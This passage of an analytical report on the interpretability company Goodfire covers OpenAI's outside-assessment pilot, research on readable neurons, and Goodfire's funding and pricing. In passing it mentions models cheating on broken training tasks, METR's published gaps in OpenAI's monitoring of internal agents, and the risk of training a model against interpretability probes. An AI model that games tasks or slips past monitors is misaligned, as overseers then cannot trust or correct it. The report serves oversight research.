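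Goodfire's assignment differs most in its audience. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on. This wording doesn't require Goodfire to publish a final report, or cover what happens if OpenAI dislikes a finding.

The terms for Apollo Research are much more detailed. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports with their methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a fact learned only in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally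 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce has six weeks and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because those models may be the company's most capable. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

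METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It had recently stress-tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and in October it published the gaps it found. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement to assess the monitors again.

Readers of the Apollo or Transluce reports should therefore be able to tell what the assessors looked at and what stopped them from looking further. Goodfire has made no comparable promise so far. That is reasonable if its job is to help engineers find faults in a training run, because the engineers need the details and the public mostly doesn't, but outsiders shouldn't treat its involvement as an audit.

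### Whether OpenAI is now a customer

Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. This is a persuasive criticism of the oversight programme, because Goodfire's findings will be used by the same people whose work it is examining, and OpenAI had recently considered buying the company.

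The same facts look better as evidence that Goodfire has a business. OpenAI has its own interpretability team, but it has let Goodfire use its own platform on training runs, which are among a lab's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI's engineers are the main users of the results, as they would be with any purchased tool. McGrath had not expected leading labs to be among Goodfire's main customers. OpenAI also stayed interested after the acquisition talks ended, which suggests that it wanted the work and not only the staff.

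However, this is one pilot at one lab, and OpenAI had other reasons to set it up. It had just had a summer of security failures, and it needed credible outside organizations to meet its public commitments. Goodfire may also earn nothing from the pilot. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. A paid renewal would be much stronger evidence of demand.

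Goodfire could benefit even without a fee. Nearly all its published research uses open-weight models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong reply to Goodfire's recent work, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, though testingthewaters expects that at least some do. OpenAI can give Goodfire the chance to find out, and if Goodfire makes its tools work on a frontier model, it will have a better product to sell to everyone else.

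The arrangement also gives Goodfire two conflicts of interest to manage. One is that Anthropic, a shareholder, competes with OpenAI, whose training runs Goodfire will examine. Investors' information rights normally cover a company's finances, not its customers' secrets, but OpenAI has good reason to want that limit in writing. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

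The other conflict is over how OpenAI uses Goodfire's findings. McGrath has said that nobody should yet train a frontier model on its internal signals. The phrase "safety improvements" covers uses that would respect that limit, such as monitoring a training run or fixing a broken task that encourages cheating, but it is broad enough to also cover rewarding the model for a low score on one of Goodfire's probes, which would violate the limit.

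### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

The research that reportedly caught Altman's attention challenges the assumption behind Goodfire's early products, that individual neurons are too mixed to interpret without an SAE. Cammarata's October 2026 essay presents evidence from both image and language models.

Part of Cammarata's case concerns a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to be superposition. If the network had stored the car feature there, later neurons should have combined the dog neurons to recover it, but Cammarata now reports that none do. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example with the right shape. He also now thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to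 the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts that the smallest networks would instead mix unrelated concepts the most, because they have the fewest neurons, so this result is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples.

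For language models, his estimates are more preliminary. Beyond the roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B that he thinks have one main job, he puts another 7% or so at two related jobs and about 2–4% at not yet understood. He counts positive and negative activations separately because a neuron affects later layers by adding a fixed list of numbers, w, multiplied by its activation, a:

contribution = a × w

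If w is (0.2, −0.5), an activation of 3 contributes (0.6, −1.5). An activation of −1 contributes (−0.2, 0.5), which pushes the later layers in the opposite direction. Positive and negative activations can therefore serve different functions.

Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of things only because of the tools researchers use. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Cammarata's team found that the extra activations often came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection.

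### Measurements by Goodfire and others

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented Goodfire's technical results. Cammarata and McGrath were among the co-authors. The team studied three questions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

1. **How many neurons matter at once?** In each layer, the researchers kept the most strongly activated 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.
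2. **How many jobs does a neuron have?** They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the patterns. Most neurons had either one group or one that accounted for nearly all their effect.
3. **Can a short description predict what a neuron does?** AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that had only the description could tell whether the neuron would activate on a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

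The third question also led to a stricter test. The researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then substituted activations that the judge had guessed from the description. Where the neuron activates strongly, the guesses reversed 73% of the repairable damage. This result is more informative than the 95%, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's subject. A description such as "shipwrecks" would pass the easier test even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

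Goodfire has a commercial interest in good news about interpretability, so results from elsewhere matter. The first and most independent of these came in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace how a model reaches an answer. Two of the co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded Transluce. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, the study in which SAEs performed badly at steering.

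Shone and Dunlap, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, then reached a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. Anyone who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

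The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. A neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without contributing both at once. But Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another old objection to studying neurons directly.

### What the critics dispute

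The best-known objections came in October, before Goodfire or Anthropic had published these measurements.

The November paper largely answers Potts's complaint that the essay was little more than a hunch, at least for one model. His other objection, that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, still stands, because a readable neuron is only the beginning of an explanation. Potts wrote his 2025 discussion paper for the meeting that Goodfire helped to organise, so he is not hostile to the field.

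Hilton's objection, with its figure of 0.01%, is about scale, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), supports his concern. It repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still nearly three times the 7.8% that Goodfire found in Qwen. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining how the neurons work together therefore becomes a bigger job as models grow.

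Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. This fits his team's view that a method should be shown to work on a task. The best evidence on tasks so far is mixed, and comes from the second part of Anthropic's study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, which did worse than prompting in AxBench. Neurons were more useful for discovery, helping an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

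Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. On current evidence, he is probably right that many neurons are easier to read than the field believed, but most of the work remains to be done, as his critics say.

### What readable neurons would mean for Goodfire

If Cammarata is right, Goodfire spent much of its first two years building tools to get around a problem that was less serious than it seemed. Ember, the Rakuten filter, the Alzheimer's study and the analysis of Olmo's training data all used SAEs. That wouldn't make their results false. Rakuten needs its filter to find phone numbers, which it can do even if the features it uses aren't the network's natural parts.

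The company had also begun to move away from SAEs before the essay appeared. By March 2026, Balsam and McGrath were telling The Cognitive Revolution about a shift towards the geometry of activations, such as the curve that pointed to fragment length in the Alzheimer's study.

Working with neurons would remove the need to train a new SAE for each model. Neurons are already part of the model, though someone still has to work out what they do. An engineer can steer with a neuron's own list of numbers, w, instead of a direction from an SAE. Neurons may also suit Silico better than SAEs, which can become less accurate as training changes a model. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned.

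Competitors can make the same savings. Training a good SAE for a large model takes money and experience, which gave Goodfire a small advantage over an ordinary engineering team, but anyone with an open-weight model can look at its neurons. Goodfire has published its methods and an atlas of the neurons it studied, and researchers connected with Anthropic and Transluce have published related methods.

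The ability to examine millions of neurons and test how they work together would remain scarce. Cammarata expects researchers to do this with experiments "at agentic scale", and Tigges and colleagues already used agents to write their descriptions. Silico, Goodfire's current product, offers something close to this, so the new research helps it while undermining the old product. The advantage would be smaller at a frontier lab, which has capable agents, plenty of computing power and its own models to practise on. OpenAI can already apply Cammarata's published ideas without buying anything, so an acquisition would mainly have added the people who know what to try next.

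## Capital raised, prices charged and income

Goodfire raised $150 million a few months before its talks with OpenAI, so it didn't need a buyer to stay in business. Whether it can remain independent for long depends on what customers pay. No revenue figure appears to be public, and US law generally doesn't require private companies to publish their accounts. However, Goodfire's prices, contract terms and interviews give some idea of where its income comes from and how much it would need to stay independent.

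### The funding rounds

Goodfire has announced three rounds, only one of them in 2025, and apparently none since February 2026.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital | Not disclosed | Deng |
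| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons | Not disclosed | Goodfire |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt | $1.25 billion | Goodfire |

The rounds add up to $207 million, but published totals differ slightly. In late 2025, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* listed its total funding as $59 million, although the two rounds it had announced by then came to $57 million. The other $2 million may be an investment the company never announced.

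Anthropic is not among the named investors in the Series B. It may be one of the unnamed "others", or it may have kept its existing shares without buying more. The Information still described Goodfire as Anthropic-backed when it reported on the talks with OpenAI.

Existing investors led both later rounds. Menlo Ventures joined the seed round before leading the Series A, and B Capital joined the Series A before leading the Series B. This is mildly encouraging, because existing investors usually know more about a company's sales than outsiders. But they also gain on paper when the share price rises, so it matters that newcomers such as DFJ Growth and Salesforce Ventures accepted the same valuation.

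### What the valuation measures

If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the Series B investors paid $150 million for 12% of the company. The valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as theirs. Founders' and employees' shares are generally worth less, because venture investors normally hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first.

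Goodfire has not published the terms of its investors' shares. Suppose all its investors have the right to recover their money before common shareholders are paid, and none ranks ahead of the others. If a buyer paid $300 million for Goodfire, about a quarter of the February valuation, the Series B investors would still recover their full $150 million. They could therefore accept a valuation of $1.25 billion without being confident that the company was worth that much.

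A valuation also reflects hopes for future income, and investors may pay a high price for a respected research team that has sold very little. OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire at a valuation of more than $5 billion is even weaker evidence of sales, because a lab could use Goodfire's researchers for its own work.

### What Silico costs

In May 2026, companies had to ask for access to Silico, and Goodfire listed no price. By August, Goodfire was selling a subscription for $1,000 a month, which Balsam discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The podcast gives this as both the individual price and the price per seat for enterprise customers. Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, a separate order form sets the fees for each contract.

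| Arrangement | Price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $1,000 a month, with half off for the first two months | Credits for roughly 5–10 autonomous experiments a week, which can also pay for GPU time |
| Customer's own computers | No charge for computing | Goodfire's agents, running on the customer's cluster |
| Research grant | Free or reduced, for a limited time | Access for researchers, particularly in the life sciences and AI safety |
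| Enterprise contract | Set in the order form, with extra charges above a usage allowance | Silico, with engineering help or joint research if agreed |

According to Verdantix, a research firm, individuals download Silico as a Mac application, while companies can run an enterprise version on their own infrastructure.

The subscription probably leaves Goodfire with little profit. Five to ten experiments a week is about 22 to 43 a month, so a customer who uses all the credits pays $23 to $46 per experiment. Goodfire pays for the language model and any GPU time out of that. Balsam wants to offer 10 to 20 experiments a week for the same subscription price, or $12 to $23 each. He said Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price" and hoped to lower the subscription price as its agents learned to work with fewer tokens.

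Silico's price looks low to a customer. Labenz compared Silico to a researcher who costs $30,000 a month, using a study that put the cost of AI work at about 3% of the human equivalent. The study didn't measure Silico, so the comparison is loose. But a researcher at that rate costs over $1,400 per working day, so Silico would pay for itself if it saved one researcher one day a month.

#### Suppliers that are also competitors

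In August, Silico's agents ran only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of each subscription therefore goes to two companies whose general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, are the obvious alternatives to Silico. If either company raised its prices, Goodfire would have to charge more, offer fewer experiments or switch to open-weight models.

Balsam argues that Silico, unlike a general agent, can train and study models with more than a trillion parameters, keep track of a long investigation, and let the user check the code and evidence behind each result. Goodfire's researchers also wrote its instructions by hand, and he says users consistently tell him it has better "research taste" than other tools, meaning it asks better questions and chooses better experiments.

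This may well be true, but Goodfire has not yet measured it, though Balsam hopes to. A fair test would give the same research question and budget to Silico and to a general agent with open-source interpretability tools.

The best evidence for Silico so far is what people have made with it. In a one-day hackathon, Goodfire's staff used it to build dangerous-protein classifiers that Balsam calls state of the art, and an audio model that he says leads for its size. The company has also several times removed half of a model's parameters without hurting its performance. These users are experts in both interpretability and Silico, so an ordinary customer should expect less.

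Outside users have had some success too. After reinforcement learning, one user's language model started nearly every answer with the same token. The user restored the variety by editing the model's weights, without repeating the training run. For a company that trains large models, avoiding one repeated run could easily save more than the price of a year's subscription.

### Research contracts

Goodfire also sells its researchers' time, and probably earns more from this than from subscriptions. In an interview with Balsam, Labenz said the company had been doing seven-figure deals with very large companies. Balsam didn't dispute this and said Goodfire would keep sending researchers to work with enterprise customers. Labenz also wrote, in The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the interview, that such projects "can easily reach 7 figures". No signed contract is public.

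A $1 million project brings in as much as 83 subscriptions do in a year. Even a few such projects could bring in more than Silico's early sales, though Goodfire has not published how much of its income comes from software and how much from research.

Silico could reduce demand for these projects, since it gives customers much of the same expertise at about one-eightieth of the price. Balsam expects to sell both. He argues that as agents improve, they need more skilled people to direct them. He considers Goodfire's researchers the most skilled in the world at this work, and points out that the number of software jobs has grown despite coding agents.

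The argument is reasonable for difficult problems, such as interpreting an unfamiliar kind of scientific model, but less convincing for routine ones. A company that wants to check a fine-tuned chatbot for common faults will probably buy a subscription or do the work itself.

Consulting is normally hard to expand because each new project needs more staff, but Goodfire's standard terms make its consulting somewhat more like product development. Unless the order form sets different terms, Goodfire owns the tools and methods it creates during a project, so one customer can pay for a technique that Goodfire later sells to others. Customers keep ownership of their models and data.

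Under Silico's terms, customers own the record of their work, including their prompts, the agents' actions and the results, but they give Goodfire a permanent licence to use it to train and improve the platform. Goodfire must not identify the customer or reveal confidential information, except as needed to provide the service. But the most valuable records will probably come from large companies, which are also the customers best able to negotiate different terms.

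Goodfire's terms also limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $12,000 for one subscription at full price. Software companies often set limits like this, but it may put off cautious buyers, because a hospital or bank relying on Silico would bear nearly all the cost of a serious mistake.

Goodfire has dealt with one common obstacle to large sales. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* (May 2026), it reported that independent auditors had tested its security controls and found no exceptions. Large companies often ask for this kind of audit before they share sensitive data, and a model's weights are among the most sensitive data an AI company has.

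### Named customers and costs

Few organisations have publicly confirmed that they pay Goodfire. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. Rakuten runs Goodfire's personal-data filter. In its funding announcement, Goodfire also names Microsoft among the partners with which it has deployed its technology, but doesn't describe the project or say whether Microsoft paid.

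Silico's known users include two companies that provide computing and tools for AI developers. Baseten has used it to study ways of reducing the memory a language model needs during long conversations, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate post-training. Both are good users to have because they understand the technical alternatives. But they may not be paying, since neither company's terms are public and Goodfire also brought in users through beta testing and grants.

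A name on a customer list may therefore represent a million-dollar contract, one month at the $500 introductory price or a free trial. The list also leaves out customers who stopped using the product. Renewals would be more informative, because if most customers who finish a first project pay for a second, Goodfire sells something they need, even if its total income is still small.

Its costs are equally hard to estimate, since the funding announcements give neither a headcount nor a computing budget. If Goodfire had 100 employees and spent $500,000 a year on each, including salary, computing and office space, it would spend $50 million a year, and the Series B alone would last three years without any income. That would give the company time to find a business that works, but training very large models could shorten that time considerably.

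### Illustration: the income behind $1.25 billion

Investors often judge a software company by dividing its valuation by its annual revenue. If they eventually value Goodfire at 20 times its revenue, it will need $62.5 million a year to justify a $1.25 billion valuation. At 10 times, it will need $125 million. The table shows how many contracts would bring in each amount, using the reported subscription price, the lower end of a seven-figure project and a hypothetical contract size in between.

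| Annual value of each contract | Contracts needed at 20 times revenue | Contracts needed at 10 times revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million research project | 63 | 125 |
| $250,000 contract | 250 | 500 |
| $12,000 subscription | About 5,200 | About 10,400 |

Goodfire could also combine them. Forty research projects and 1,875 subscriptions would bring in $62.5 million.

Staffing 63 research projects a year would be difficult. If each project occupies three researchers for six months, the work would need about 95 full-time researchers. Few people have the necessary skills, and the frontier labs want to hire them too. Investors also tend to value consulting firms at much lower multiples of revenue than software companies, because consulting income stops when the staff stop working. If investors valued Goodfire at twice its revenue, it would need revenue of $625 million a year to justify the same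 valuation.

Subscriptions avoid this problem, but 5,200 is a lot for a specialist tool. There may not be that many people whose main work is interpretability. Balsam describes Silico as a fairly general tool for machine-learning research. That gives it a much larger market but also puts it in more direct competition with Claude Code and Codex, whose makers supply Silico's models.

These multiples are assumptions. Investors sometimes pay much higher multiples for fast-growing AI companies, and at 50 times revenue Goodfire would need only $25 million in annual revenue. It may be able to reach that, but it would have to keep growing to maintain that multiple.

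### Illustration: earning $60 million from monitors

A vendor could earn money from monitoring without adding a researcher for every new customer. The reported figures for Goodfire's inside-out monitors imply a saving of about $199,800 per million exchanges compared with an LLM judge. If the customer kept nine-tenths of this, the vendor would charge the remaining $19,980. The vendor would then have to monitor about 3 billion exchanges a year, or 8.2 million a day, to earn $60 million a year, roughly the income implied by a multiple of 20.

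The result depends almost entirely on which judge the monitor replaces. The other two rows use the cheaper judges from the earlier discussion of monitoring costs.

| Judge being replaced | Cost of judge per million exchanges | Vendor's tenth of the saving | Exchanges needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive judge, long exchanges | $200,000 | $19,980 | 8.2 million |
| Judge 50 times cheaper, same exchanges | $4,000 | About $380 | 430 million |
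| Cheap judge, short conversations | $1,000 | About $100 | 1.6 billion |

A handful of companies that run AI agents at large scale could plausibly supply 8.2 million exchanges a day. Very few services handle hundreds of millions a day, and the biggest belong to companies that can build their own monitors.

Even the top row is optimistic, because it assumes that customers would otherwise spend $600 million a year on judges. Many would check a sample instead. A company that sent 1% of its exchanges to the expensive judge would pay $2,000 per million exchanges. With the vendor's fee, the monitor would cost about $20,165, ten times as much. The vendor would then have to persuade the company that checking every exchange is worth the extra money. That argument is reasonable where one missed attack could be very costly, but it is harder to make than offering to cut the customer's bill.

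A vendor could instead charge a fixed fee to build a monitor and update it for each new model, which would suit customers with less traffic.

### Guide Labs and Transluce

Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, so customers don't need a separate tool to interpret them. It raised about $9 million in a 2024 seed round led by Initialized Capital. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and said it planned to build a larger model and sell access to it.

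Transluce is a non-profit that relies on donations and grants. It publishes tools and data for studying AI models, including Docent, which helps researchers analyse transcripts of AI agents.

| Organisation | Funding | Main product | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $207 million in announced rounds | Silico and research on customers' models | Subscriptions and research contracts, amounts undisclosed |
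| Guide Labs | About $9 million in its seed round | Language models designed to be interpretable | Planned sales of access to its models |
| Transluce | Donations and grants | Public tools, research and assessments of AI models | Mainly donors |

Guide Labs has a simpler product to sell, because companies already pay for access to language models. But its models have to compete with ordinary ones on quality and price as well as interpretability. Google DeepMind's team doubts that building interpretable networks from scratch will become cheap enough at the frontier. Goodfire avoids competing with ordinary models by working on ones that other companies have already trained. It has announced more than 20 times as much funding as Guide Labs, so it can afford to try several products.

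Transluce competes with Goodfire in some research but also helps it. Transluce's public WeirdChat dataset collects questions that reliably get strange answers from language models. One asks whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home, given that everyone else has had eight, and models consistently say yes. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that a Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and that turning it up corrected the answer without side effects.

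Free work like this limits what Goodfire can charge for basic tools, but it also gives the company problems it can use to demonstrate its paid tools. Donors can support research that has no buyer, so Transluce depends less on the companies whose models it studies. But donors are unlikely to give it close to $150 million at once, so Goodfire will find it easier to fund expensive work on the largest models.
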